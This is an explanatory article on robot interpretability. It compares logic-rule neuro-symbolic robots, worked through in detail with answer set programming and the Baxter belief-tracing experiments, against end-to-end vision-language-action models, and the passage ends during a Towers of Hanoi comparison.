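# Interpretability of hybrid robots: explicit logical rules compared with end-to-end deep networks

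## How the two kinds of robot decide, and what it means to inspect a decision

Interpretability in robotics is the extent to which a person can find out why a robot did what it did. An engineer needs it to repair a robot that keeps dropping things, and an investigator needs it after an accident. Interpretability depends largely on how the robot chooses its actions, and robots that use explicit logical rules do this very differently from those that use end-to-end deep networks.

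A hybrid robot system uses neural networks to perceive its surroundings and often to move, but it chooses what to do by reasoning over explicit facts and rules. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training, rather than from written instructions. Researchers call a hybrid neuro-symbolic when its rules are logical. An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that turns sensor input into movement commands, with no hand-defined steps in between. The main kind today is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make one by further training a model pretrained on images and text to output robot movements, so that the robot can follow instructions in ordinary language.

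Supporters of hybrids often argue that they are easier to inspect. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the engineering company Bosch, makes this case. It argues that VLAs give an operator few ways to state prohibitions for the robot, or to check afterwards that it kept to them. Whether hybrids do better depends on what each design leaves for an inspector to examine. A single household task, putting a cup on a shelf, shows the difference.

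### The cup in a hybrid system

A perception network turns camera images into predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects, such as on(cup, table), free(hand) and space(shelf). The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world is called its grounding. In a hybrid robot, the network usually supplies this link, because the logic does not specify what a cup looks like.

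Rules then add facts that no camera can show. Suppose the network outputs glass(cup). Engineers have written one rule that classifies glass things as fragile and another that limits the grip force on fragile things, so the system concludes that the hand must close gently. The chain of facts and rules behind a conclusion is called its derivation, and the system can print it.

Next comes the planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. It needs a description of every action in terms of preconditions (what must be true before the robot may start) and effects (what becomes true or false afterwards). For the cup, three actions are enough:

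| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick(cup) | at(robot, table), on(cup, table), free(hand) | holding(cup) | on(cup, table), free(hand) |
| go(table, shelf) | at(robot, table) | at(robot, shelf) | at(robot, table) |
| place(cup, shelf) | at(robot, shelf), holding(cup), space(shelf) | on(cup, shelf), free(hand) | holding(cup) |

In symbols, a state $s$ is the set of predicates that are true at some moment. The robot may perform an action $a$ only if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the state afterwards is

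$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and $\mathrm{del}(a)$ are the predicates that the action makes true and false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and if the last state contains the goal, on(cup, shelf). Pick, go, place is valid. Go, place is not, because holding(cup) is missing when the robot reaches the shelf.

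Anyone can check this by hand, but the check won't show why the planner produced this plan rather than another valid one. That depends on the search, which in a realistic kitchen may go through thousands of candidates before it stops.

Programs called controllers then turn pick(cup) into motion of the joints and fingers. Some are hand-written, and others are neural networks.

Wickramarachchi and colleagues work through a similar pipeline for a robot that fastens screws. Its perception stage attaches a source and a confidence to each fact it outputs. A vision model identifies an object as a screw (0.93) with an M3 thread (0.70), while the factory's data show that the hole is also M3 and that its material is an aluminium alloy (both 1.00). The planner then looks up whether the screw fits the hole, which screwdriver it needs and how hard the robot may turn it. A table gives the limit as 0.6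 newton-metres. The planner outputs five actions: pick, align, insert, tighten and verify the torque. It checks all of them against the constraints before the controller receives them. Tightening stops if the resistance climbs too fast, which is a sign that the screw has gone in crooked.

An auditor could see from such a log that the planner returns a plain "True" for whether the screw fits the hole, even though this result depends on a thread size that the vision model estimated with a confidence of only 0.70. The torque limit is more reliable because it comes from the stored data. The planner can reject facts whose confidence is too low, which helps as long as the confidences are accurate. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* is a proposal without experiments, so we don't yet know how often they would be.

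### The same cup in a vision-language-action model

A VLA receives the camera images, the sentence "put the cup on the shelf" and readings from the robot's own joints. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the state of the robot's body. $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ movement commands. The policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible chunks given what the robot observes. The robot carries out all or part of one chunk, then observes again.

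Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a recent model in enough detail to follow the numbers. Their simulated robot has a camera on its head and one at each wrist. Each image becomes 256 tokens, a token being a list of numbers that a language model can process as it would a word. The image tokens pass through a pretrained vision-language model along with tokens for the positions of the joints. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into 30 consecutive commands. Every command consists of 21 numbers: three for the mobile base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. One look at the cup therefore yields 630 numbers. (This particular model replaces the written instruction with a learned code for each of its 100 tasks. Most VLAs do take in the words.)

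The network's computation contains no line such as on(cup, table). It must contain information about the cup's position, since the arm reaches for the cup. But that information is in the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and no engineer gave them individual meanings.

An inspector can still examine the network, often with an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that carry most weight when the network produces a movement. Larchenko and colleagues drew such maps for a model carried over from their 2025 competition entry. The maps highlighted the same few spots in all three cameras in every frame, whatever the robot was doing. The spots were left over from pretraining, and surplus attention collected there. After the team gave the model dedicated places for that surplus, the maps followed the objects and the grippers. They have no evidence that the change made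 the robot more successful. Their 2025 entry had won that year's competition, so good performance evidently did not require maps that a person could use.

The hierarchical VLAs that Kadam and Parsa describe fall between the two designs. An upper network outputs an intermediate result, such as a subtask in words or a path across the image, and a lower network turns it into movement. Google DeepMind has built a similar system, presented in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). One VLA controls a humanoid's entire body as it walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it into a bin on the bottom shelf. For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model plans the steps and tracks progress. It helps that a person can read those steps, but a network generated them, so the person can't trace a step to its preconditions as they could with place(cup, shelf).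 A separate problem is that a model's own words may not give its actual reasons.

Both designs use a neural network to see. The hybrid differs in that some of its computation between seeing and moving has named parts.

### Which design leads in 2026

End-to-end models lead robotics research. Kadam and Parsa trace their development from RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), in July 2023, to models that clean homes that were not in their training data. Even Wickramarachchi and colleagues, who want something other than a pure VLA, credit such systems with major progress in robot learning. Parada notes, however, that most robots in everyday use still run pre-programmed routines or have a human operator.

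The models that lead the research do not do housework reliably. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) gave entrants 100 full-length household tasks in simulated homes. Larchenko and colleagues came ninth. Their VLA alone scored 0.392 out of 1. Their public submission added some help from a language model and fully completed the task in 27.3% of its attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-place entry, which used a world-action model, a close relative of the VLA that predicts future camera images as well as movements.

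The scoring uses logical predicates, as the rule-based design does. Each task has a list of goal predicates, and an attempt's score is the fraction that are true at the end. The simulator can calculate this because it stores the exact position of every object, but a robot in a real kitchen has to use a camera to work out which predicates are true.

General-purpose language models have recently become a third way to control robots. On 14 of the tasks, Larchenko and colleagues had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot through tools for observing and moving. The agent averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the VLA. The researchers chose them because the agent had done better on them in earlier trials, so the gap probably overstates its advantage on housework in general. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) also reports that frontier language models can now issue robot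 actions directly, though their reliability varies by task.

Benchmark scores can also miss failures that matter for safety. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene. For instance, a policy might have learned to reach for the spot where cups usually stood during training. A test that always puts the cup there would never reveal this, but inspecting the policy's internals might.

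### Four questions for an inspector

To inspect a decision is to use some record of it to find out why the robot acted as it did. The record may be a derivation, a log of sensor readings, an attention map or a sentence that the robot produced. Records can let an inspector down in several unrelated ways, so it pays to ask about each separately:

- Is the record faithful?
- Do its symbols mean what they say?
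- Can a person read it correctly?
- Does it cover the part that failed?

Suppose the hybrid robot lifts the cup, and the cup slips and breaks. The log contains a derivation: the cup is glass, glass things are fragile, and fragile things get a gentle grip. If that last rule set the hand's force limit, the derivation is faithful, because it describes the computation that produced the decision. If a separate program wrote the text afterwards, based on what such a robot would normally do, the text may be wrong, and reading it more closely will not show whether it is.

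If the cup was in fact stoneware, the derivation is still faithful and the rules worked as written, but glass(cup) was false. A single error like this is easy to spot once somebody looks at the pieces. A systematic error is worse, for example if the network outputs glass(x) for anything shiny. Training can also produce symbols that have the wrong meaning even though the system's answers are right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

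Larchenko and colleagues found a mild case of mislabelling in their own work. Their VLA tracks which stage of a task the robot has reached, and in 2025 they defined the stages by dividing each demonstration into equal stretches of time. When they compared these stages with the annotated steps of the tasks, only half of the frames in an average stage belonged to its most common step. Someone who took a stage to mean "opening the fridge" would have been wrong about half the time. For 2026, the team based the stages on the annotated steps instead.

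How well someone understands a record depends on the reader as much as on the record. Nobody has much trouble following three lines about glass and grip, but people might struggle with three hundred lines, or with a short formula in unfamiliar notation. This is a particular problem if they misunderstand the record but are confident that they understood it. Only tests with people can show how well readers understand these records.

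Finally, the gentle grip may have been correct, but the fingers may have closed a fraction of a second late. The planner treats pick(cup) as one symbol, while the controller beneath it issues a long series of commands, none of which appears in the derivation. A record can therefore be faithful, well grounded and easy to read without covering the part of the robot that failed. The screw-fastening design handles this better than a planner alone would, because it also keeps the sensor logs from each attempt.

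A VLA's activations are trivially faithful because they are the computation itself, and they cover everything from pixels to motor commands. But they lack symbols with known meanings, so a person can read very little in them. Most attempts to explain a VLA try to add such symbols from outside, which makes it doubtful that the explanations are faithful to the computation.

### The older dispute over readable models

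Researchers debated much of this before VLAs existed, mostly in relation to programs that predict illness or crime. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for serious decisions people should build models that are interpretable from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterward. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong one time in ten, a user can't tell whether it is wrong about the case at hand.

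Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain its decisions, since an imitation can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

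Rudin also denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. This part of the argument applies least well to robots, because Rudin makes it chiefly for structured data, where every input already has a meaning, and a single pixel has almost none. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for vision, and offers a partial answer in networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. Hybrids avoid the difficulty by leaving vision to an ordinary network and applying the rules only once predicates are available.

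In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions whether any type of model is inherently readable. Calling a model transparent can mean that a person could step through the whole computation in a reasonable time, or that each part has a plain meaning. Rules written in words may have plain meanings but be far too numerous to step through, and Lipton concludes that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore vague unless it specifies which sense is meant.

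Rudin and Lipton disagree less than this suggests. Like Lipton, Rudin wants models to be short, citing the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and objects to algorithms that use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. For robots, it matters whether the whole model has to be short or only the explanation of each decision. Rudin points out that each decision from a large logical model can still have a short explanation, and Lipton similarly accepts that the path to one answer in a decision tree may be much smaller than the whole tree.

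Suppose the household robot has 2,000 rules and used four of them to choose its grip. An investigator who wants to know why the cup broke needs to read only those four. A safety engineer who wants to know whether the robot could ever close its hand at full force on a child's fingers needs, in principle, to read all 2,000, so Lipton's doubt applies in full. The engineer can still have another program search the rules for a combination that would allow this, which requires explicit rules but no human reader. The answer would still depend on the perception network recognising a child's fingers.

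*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers in the field, allows for both views. It draws on discussions at an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The researchers consider neuro-symbolic models typically interpretable by design when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They give no figure for the bound and report no experiments on whether people can follow reasoning of any given length.

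Agreement on meaning is a demanding requirement. Marra and colleagues point out that a network's output can be kept between 0 and 1, like a probability, even if the computation doesn't follow the rules of probability. The 0.70 beside the screw's thread size may therefore not be a probability.

Their account also depends on the symbolic part still being there when the robot runs. Some methods use logical rules only to shape a network during training, so the finished system cannot print a derivation. If the rules remain, a person can test the trace as well as read it, for example by changing glass(cup) to stoneware(cup), running the planner again and seeing whether the grip changes. A person can't make the same edit in a VLA because it has no labelled place for that fact.

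Even when both conditions are met, Marra and colleagues say, the explanations are faithful only to the explicit symbolic computation and do not show how the network arrived at its symbols. In the case of the broken cup, an investigator can trace the derivation back to glass(cup) but no further. To find out why the network mistook stoneware for glass, the investigator has to examine its activations, and is then in much the same position as someone inspecting a VLA.

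## A robot that answers "why" from its own logic program

Tiago Mota and Mohan Sridharan have developed one of the most complete examples of a robot that can produce such derivations. Their robot, a two-armed Baxter, rearranges cubes, a tennis ball, a toy pig and other small objects on a table. A person can ask why it picked up one block, why it did not pick up another, or why it believed that a third was underneath. *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021) describes how the robot finds its answers in the same rules and facts that it used to plan. This makes the robot a favorable test case for the claim that explicit rules make robots easy to inspect.

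These rules and facts form a logic program. It contains the sizes, surfaces and relative positions that the robot's vision software estimates, along with general knowledge, for example that the robot cannot lift a block while another block is on top of it.

### Facts, rules and "not known to be true"

The robot uses answer set programming, in which engineers describe a problem in logical rules and a general-purpose program, the solver, finds the solutions. A fact is a statement that the solver takes as true, such as small(cup). A rule has a conclusion that holds whenever all the rule's conditions do. A constraint is a rule without a conclusion that excludes any situation in which all its conditions hold. Newer systems still use the method. *NeSyC* (2025), for example, applies it to agents that keep learning as their surroundings change.

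In these programs, the word "not" stands for what logicians call default negation. The condition "not p" holds if the program gives no reason to believe p. The
condition ¬p is stronger and holds only if the program has established that p is false. Mota and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a book, with a sensor that can't reliably tell whether the book is in its grip. One rule forbids the robot to put an object down if "not in_hand(object)" holds, so the robot isn't allowed to try to put the book down if the program hasn't established whether the robot is holding it. With ¬ in place of "not", the rule would stop the robot only if the program had established that the robot wasn't holding the book.

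Default negation also lets engineers write rules of thumb. In this one, the arrow means "if":

$$\mathrm{unstable}(A) \leftarrow \mathrm{above}(A,B),\ \mathrm{large}(A),\ \mathrm{small}(B),\ \mathrm{not}\ \mathrm{stable}(A)$$

A large object on a small one is unstable unless the program has reason to believe otherwise.

The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that the program fully supports. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) gives the standard test. For a program $P$ and a candidate set $I$, the test removes every rule that contains "not p" for some p in $I$, then removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, which leaves a simpler program, $P^I$. The candidate is an answer set if $I$ satisfies every rule of $P^I$ and no smaller subset of $I$ does.

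Suppose a large box stands on a small cup, and the program has three facts: above(box, cup), large(box) and small(cup). One candidate contains these facts and unstable(box). It doesn't contain stable(box), so the test keeps the rule but removes its "not" condition. The rule then yields unstable(box), and the candidate passes. Another candidate contains the three facts and stable(box). Here the test deletes the rule, nothing supports stable(box), and the candidate fails. The program therefore has one answer set, in which the box is unstable. If an engineer adds the fact stable(box), perhaps after gluing the box to the cup, the program no longer concludes unstable(box). In ordinary mathematical logic, by contrast, a new fact can never remove an earlier conclusion.

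*Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) distinguishes reading an answer set as the solution to a search problem from reading it as a set of beliefs that an agent might hold. Both readings apply to the Baxter's answer sets. The robot's "beliefs" are just the statements in the answer set, which include its plan.

The solver plans by guessing and checking. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) illustrate this in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* with a short program for stacking blocks. One rule lets the solver choose an action for each time step. Other rules state what each action changes, and constraints rule out any sequence that violates a precondition or misses the goal. Each remaining answer set contains a plan and a description of the scene at every step.

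### A blocks problem worked in full

This problem is a simplified version of the ones Mota and colleagues gave their robot. A blue block is on an orange block, which is on a red one. The red block, a purple block and a tennis ball are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the table. In the rules, $t$ is the time step, and X and Y can be any objects.

| Rule | In words |
| --- | --- |
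| in_hand(X, t+1) ← pickup(X, t) | After the robot picks X up, X is in its hand |
| on(X, Y, t+1) ← putdown(X, Y, t) | After the robot puts X down on Y, X is on Y |
| on(X, Y, t+1) ← on(X, Y, t), not ¬on(X, Y, t+1) | X stays on Y unless something shows that it has moved |
| above(X, Y, t) ← on(X, Y, t) | If X is on Y, X is above Y |
| below(Y, X, t) ← above(X, Y, t) | If X is above Y, Y is below X |
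| ¬pickup(X, t) ← below(X, Y, t) | The robot can't pick up X if X is below something |
| ¬pickup(X, t) ← in_hand(Y, t) | The robot can't pick anything up if its hand is full |
| ¬putdown(X, Y, t) ← not in_hand(X, t) | The robot can't put X down unless it knows that it is holding X |
| ¬putdown(X, Y, t) ← irregular(Y) | The robot can't put anything on an irregular surface |

The table leaves out some bookkeeping rules, such as that X is no longer in the hand after the robot puts it down and that a block has room for only one other block on top. The facts describe the starting positions and include irregular(ball).

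The robot can't start with the orange block, because the blue one is on it. Nor can it reach the goal in fewer than four actions. One answer set contains this plan:

- Step 0: pickup(blue)
- Step 1: putdown(blue, purple)
- Step 2: pickup(orange)
- Step 3: putdown(orange, table)

Suppose a person asks why the robot picked up the blue block at step 0. The robot's question-answering program checks the later actions and the rules that could have prevented them. It finds that below(orange, blue) would have prevented pickup(orange). This statement was true at step 0 but not at step 1, so picking up the blue block removed that obstacle. The robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

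If the person asks why the robot didn't put the blue block on the tennis ball, the program searches for rules whose conclusion is ¬putdown(blue, ball, 1). The rule about irregular surfaces matches, and its condition is in the answer set. The robot answers, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

Why the robot didn't put the blue block on the table is harder to explain. That would have worked just as well, and a second answer set contains that plan. No rule forbids the action, so there is no condition to cite. Sridharan (2023), in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, notes that the robot's plan for a similar problem had equally valid alternatives. As with the cup, the choice between valid plans came from the search, and an answer set doesn't record it.

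### Tracing a belief back to its source

A person may also want to know why the robot believed that the purple block was below the blue one at step 3. Here the robot uses belief tracing, which works backwards from a conclusion:

1. Find every rule whose conclusion matches the belief.
2. Fill in the objects and the time, and check whether the answer set contains the rule's conditions.
3. If it does, start a branch and store the rule and its conditions there.
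4. Treat each condition as a new belief to explain, and repeat until no rule supports it any further.

The purple block was below the blue block at step 3 because the blue block was above it. The blue block was above the purple block because it was on top of it. It was on top at step 3 because it had been there at step 2 and nothing showed that it had moved. It was there at step 2 because the robot had put it there at step 1. The trace ends at this action, and the robot can answer, "Because I put the blue block on the purple block at step 1." Other traces end at an observation. For example, the robot believed that the orange block was below the blue block at the start because it saw them that way.

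The same method explains why the robot did not do something. Suppose someone asks why it did not pick up the purple block at step 3. Two rules forbade this: the blue block was on top, and the orange block was already in the robot's hand. Each rule produces a branch, and both branches are correct. In the 2021 version the robot chooses a branch at random, while in Sridharan's 2023 account it chooses one of the shortest. Either way, the person hears only one reason. If that reason is the blue block, they might conclude that moving it would have been enough, when the robot's hand was also full, so an investigator would do better to ask for every branch.

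A tracing program must also avoid circular explanations. In one of the trees that Mota and colleagues publish, a branch derives "blue is above purple" from "purple is below blue", the belief being explained. The path they highlight avoids this loop and ends at an action. Cabalar and Muñiz rule out loops by defining an explanation as a graph without them, which links each true statement to the rule and conditions behind it.

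Once the trace is complete, the robot puts the trace's statements into sentence templates with a fixed vocabulary, so the wording cannot add a reason that was not in the trace. It also highlights the relevant objects in the camera image, which helps a person notice when the robot has misjudged the scene.

The derivation proves that the belief follows from the robot's rules, but it isn't a faithful record of how the solver reached that belief. It cites only rules in the robot's program and statements in its answer set, and these did determine which plans were allowed. But the tracing program builds the derivation after the solver has finished. The robot's solver relies on SAT solving, a general-purpose search method for logical formulas. *grASP* (2021), which presents an alternative solver, points out that solvers of this type do not keep track of the program's structure while they work, which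 makes justifying their results a major problem. For most questions, a person probably needs the proof rather than a record of the search.

### When the rules cannot decide

The robot also has to judge whether a stack is stable and whether one object partly hides another (occlusion). It tries its rules first. If they give no answer, it uses a convolutional network, a type of deep network designed for images. *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (Sridharan and Mota, 2022) describes this process in detail.

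The network receives only the relevant part of the image. For example, to judge whether a stack of a toy duck, a red can and a white cube is stable, the robot looks up its rules about stability, which include the relation "above". It then crops the image to the objects that are above one another, leaving out the mug and pitcher nearby. The researchers tried two well-known networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet alone, using whole images, needed about 1,000 training images to reach 77% accuracy. When the rules decided the cases they could and selected the crops for the rest, about 600 images were enough to reach the same accuracy.

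The robot treats any case its rules cannot settle as a sign that a rule is missing or wrong. During training, it uses the same crops, with their correct labels, to build a decision tree. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions, such as whether an object is above another and whether the lower one has an irregular surface. Each path through the tree can become a rule, which the researchers call an axiom. A path qualifies if at least 95% of the examples at its end have the same label and at least 5% of the training examples support it. The robot then checks each candidate rule on the half of the examples it set aside. It repeats the procedure 100 times with different splits and keeps the rules that appear in at least 40% of the rounds.

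The robot learns rules about actions from unexpected outcomes. If an expected effect doesn't occur, the robot's rules are probably missing a precondition, and if an unexpected effect occurs, they are probably missing an effect. The robot simulates the action in many starting states and builds a decision tree that separates the unexpected outcomes from the rest.

In an example from Sridharan and Mota, a robot had to put the red can on the white cube. It did not yet know that irregular surfaces make stacks unstable, so it planned to put the cube on the duck and the can on the cube. The cube did not stay on the duck. The robot learned the missing rule, and when it received the same task again, it put the cube on the table.

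Learning also lets the robot answer more questions. In a dialogue from *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020), a person asks the robot why it believed that a white block was on a green can. The robot had put the block there, but it couldn't give this as the reason until it had learned the rule that putting X down on Y causes X to be on Y.

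### What the experiments measured

For the main experiment, Mota and colleagues arranged 5 to 7 real objects in 40 different ways. They gave the robot five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each plan, making 200 plans and 800 questions. They did the same with 40 simulated scenes of 7 to 9 objects. They compared a version of the robot that lacked some of the rules about its domain with one that had learned them.

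They tested the learning separately by deleting five rules, three about preconditions and two about effects, and running the learning procedure 20 times. About 96% of the rules the robot learned were correct, and it recovered about 95% of the missing ones. These figures count a rule as correct even if it includes an unnecessary condition. In one such rule, an object leaves the hand when the robot puts it down, provided the robot isn't holding another object. If only exact matches count, the figures fall to 69% and 78%.

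Adding the missing rules reduced the share of plans for real scenes that failed to reach the goal from 49% to zero, and raised the share that reached it in the fewest possible steps from 40% to 90%. In the simulated scenes, no plan failed with the rules added, but the share that reached the goal in the fewest steps rose only from 14% to 30%. The researchers attribute this weaker result to the larger number of objects, many of them small, and say they need to study complex scenes further.

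To score the explanations, the researchers compared the statements in each answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the robot's statements that belonged in the answer, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the robot included. The results for real scenes were:

| Question | Precision, rules missing | Precision, rules learned | Recall, rules missing | Recall, rules learned |
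| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was the plan? | 78.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Why this action? | 76.3% | 95.3% | 66.8% | 95.3% |
| Why not that action? | 96.6% | 96.6% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Why this belief? | 96.7% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 100% |

These are good scores, and the results for simulated scenes were similar. The rare errors with the learned rules were unnecessary statements in the answers.

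But the experiment compared the robot only with a version of the same system that had rules missing. It shows that a robot explains itself better when it has the relevant rules, which is not very surprising, but not that this robot explains itself better than an end-to-end policy. The closest comparison of that kind is in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning Guiding Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (Riley and Sridharan, 2019), which tested an earlier system against a purely neural one. The earlier system answered explanatory questions about images more accurately, and classified images better when training data were scarce. With more data, the two classified images about equally well. However, the neural system did not control a robot.

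The reference answers are another limitation. The researchers produced them partly by hand and partly by automatically selecting relevant statements. High scores therefore mean that the robot retrieved the statements its designers expected, and Sridharan says the evaluation included no studies with human participants. The scores also do not measure whether the statements were true of the objects on the table. The robot misjudged spatial relations about 15% of the time, yet its recall for questions about beliefs was 100%, probably because the researchers accepted the robot's own record of the scene when they produced the reference answers.

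### Where the derivations stop or mislead

An error in perception can affect every conclusion derived from it. The robot accepts an observation as a fact if its probability is high enough, for example at least 0.9, and then treats it as certain, so the derivation doesn't show whether the probability was 0.91 or 0.99. The definitions of the symbols can also be wrong. Under Sridharan and Mota's hand-written definition of "in", anything mostly inside a box drawn around an object is in the object, so a book under a large table counts as being in the table. An engineer can find this error by reading the definition, but such errors are much harder to find when a network has learned the meaning of its own symbols.

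As with the broken cup, the derivation stops at the network's output, in this case that a stack is unstable. Mota and colleagues suggest that the learned rules help explain this output, because the robot learns them from the same images as the network. But the rules are limited evidence of how the network classifies stacks. The decision tree learns from the correct labels, not from the network's outputs, so its rules describe what makes stacks unstable in the training images. The network may use something else, such as the colour of the background. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies more strongly than usual here, since the tree isn't trained to imitate the network.

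Learned rules can also be wrong. In one test of Sridharan and Mota's system, the robot learned that an object is not hidden if it is above another object, which is no reason at all. The system has a way of forgetting such rules. Each rule has a strength of

$$e^{-\alpha n},$$

where $n$ is the number of time steps since the robot learned it and $\alpha$ starts at 1. The robot drops the rule when its strength falls below 0.1, which takes three steps if nothing reinforces it. The bad rule about hidden objects lasted until the eighth of ten learning cycles. Until then, a derivation could have cited it in the same form as any correct rule.

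Rules of thumb are harder to learn than strict rules. In learning tests, the robot's precision was 78% and its recall 62% for rules of thumb, compared with 98% and 100% for strict rules. One rule of thumb that remained through all ten cycles was that an object is unstable if it is above another. This may fit the training images, in which the simulator stacked objects with random misalignments, but it would work poorly for neatly stacked objects, such as plates in a cupboard.

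A wrong rule could last indefinitely if the robot uses it often, because each use restores the rule to full strength. A wrong prohibition might be especially persistent, because a robot that obeys it seldom sees evidence against it. The robot can make an exception to a rule of thumb if it has no other way to reach its goal, as it did when a person asked it to put the tennis ball on the small blue cube. An engineer who reads a bad rule can also delete it.

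Derivations also become harder to use as programs grow, partly because there can be so many of them. Cabalar and Muñiz illustrate this with a row of firing squads on successive hills. Each squad has a captain and two riflemen, who both fire when the captain signals. Each captain after the first signals on hearing a shot from either rifleman on the previous hill. With $n$ squads, the program has one answer set with $3n+1$ true statements, but $2^n$ explanations, because an explanation can cite either rifleman's shot on each hill. Ten squads give 31 statements and 1,024 explanations. A household robot that could confirm each step of a job with either its camera or a touch sensor would have the same problem. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) shows that the number of justifications can also grow exponentially under several other definitions.

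A single derivation can also be long and full of conditions that are true but uninformative. Saribatur and colleagues shorten derivations by removing conditions that make no difference in any of the cases at hand, which reduced the time people took to answer in their experiment. Sridharan's 2023 version of the robot plans at two levels, so it can describe a trip to fetch a cup either room by room or in smaller movements, depending on how much detail the person wants. Neither method has been tested on a program for a whole house, and the main experiments used at most nine objects.

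As with the cup, the derivation does not cover the hand's movements, and manipulation failed about 15% of the time. If the robot drops the block, it can explain why it tried to pick the block up, but not why its grip failed.

### Keeping the source and confidence of each fact

The screw-fastening design from Bosch keeps each fact's source and confidence, so it avoids the loss of information at the 0.9 threshold. If Baxter's threshold were applied to the example from Wickramarachchi and colleagues, the screw (0.93) and the screwdriver (0.91) would become certain facts. The program would omit the screw's thread size, the type of screwdriver (0.82) and the threaded hole (0.88), so the robot would have no location for inserting the screw.

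The Bosch design keeps all of these facts, but it doesn't calculate confidences for the conclusions it draws from them. For example, it marks the hole as a candidate target for the screw, but labels this fact only as "derived", without a confidence value. An auditor would have to go back to the facts behind it to work out how far to trust it.

The Bosch design also handles learned rules more cautiously than the Baxter, which adds a rule once it has passed the statistical tests. In the Bosch example, screws repeatedly go in crooked, and the system proposes lowering the torque limit for that thread and material from 0.60 to 0.55 newton-metres. A human expert has to review the change before it takes effect. This should catch some of the bad rules that the Baxter would accept, if the expert has time to consider each one properly. If a screw jams in the meantime, the robot reverses, realigns it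 and tries again, and calls for help if that fails.

The Bosch design still has no experimental results. Mota and Sridharan's system treats uncertainty much more simply, but it has run on a physical robot and answered hundreds of questions.

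## The same puzzle given to a planning robot and an end-to-end robot

A team at Tufts University made the comparison that the Baxter experiments lacked, using a different neuro-symbolic robot. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this robot and a VLA on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Both systems controlled the same simulated arm and received images from the same two cameras. The researchers used numbered blocks instead of disks and flat platforms instead of rods, so that fewer attempts would fail through clumsy handling.

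### How each robot learned the puzzle

The neuro-symbolic robot learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and putting it down somewhere else, none of which showed the whole puzzle. The learning method comes from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A person labels each demonstrated transition and compares before-and-after pictures to decide which show the same arrangement of blocks. This produces a graph whose nodes are arrangements and whose links are moves. An answer set solver then looks for the simplest predicates and action rules that would generate the graph.

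As Duggan and colleagues say, nobody specified the rules of the task by hand, but the graph contains much of the same information, and the VLA received no such graph. Three blocks on three platforms have 27 legal arrangements, and no link leads to an arrangement with a larger block on a smaller one. The method assumes that the graph is complete, so the solver treats a missing link as an impossible move.

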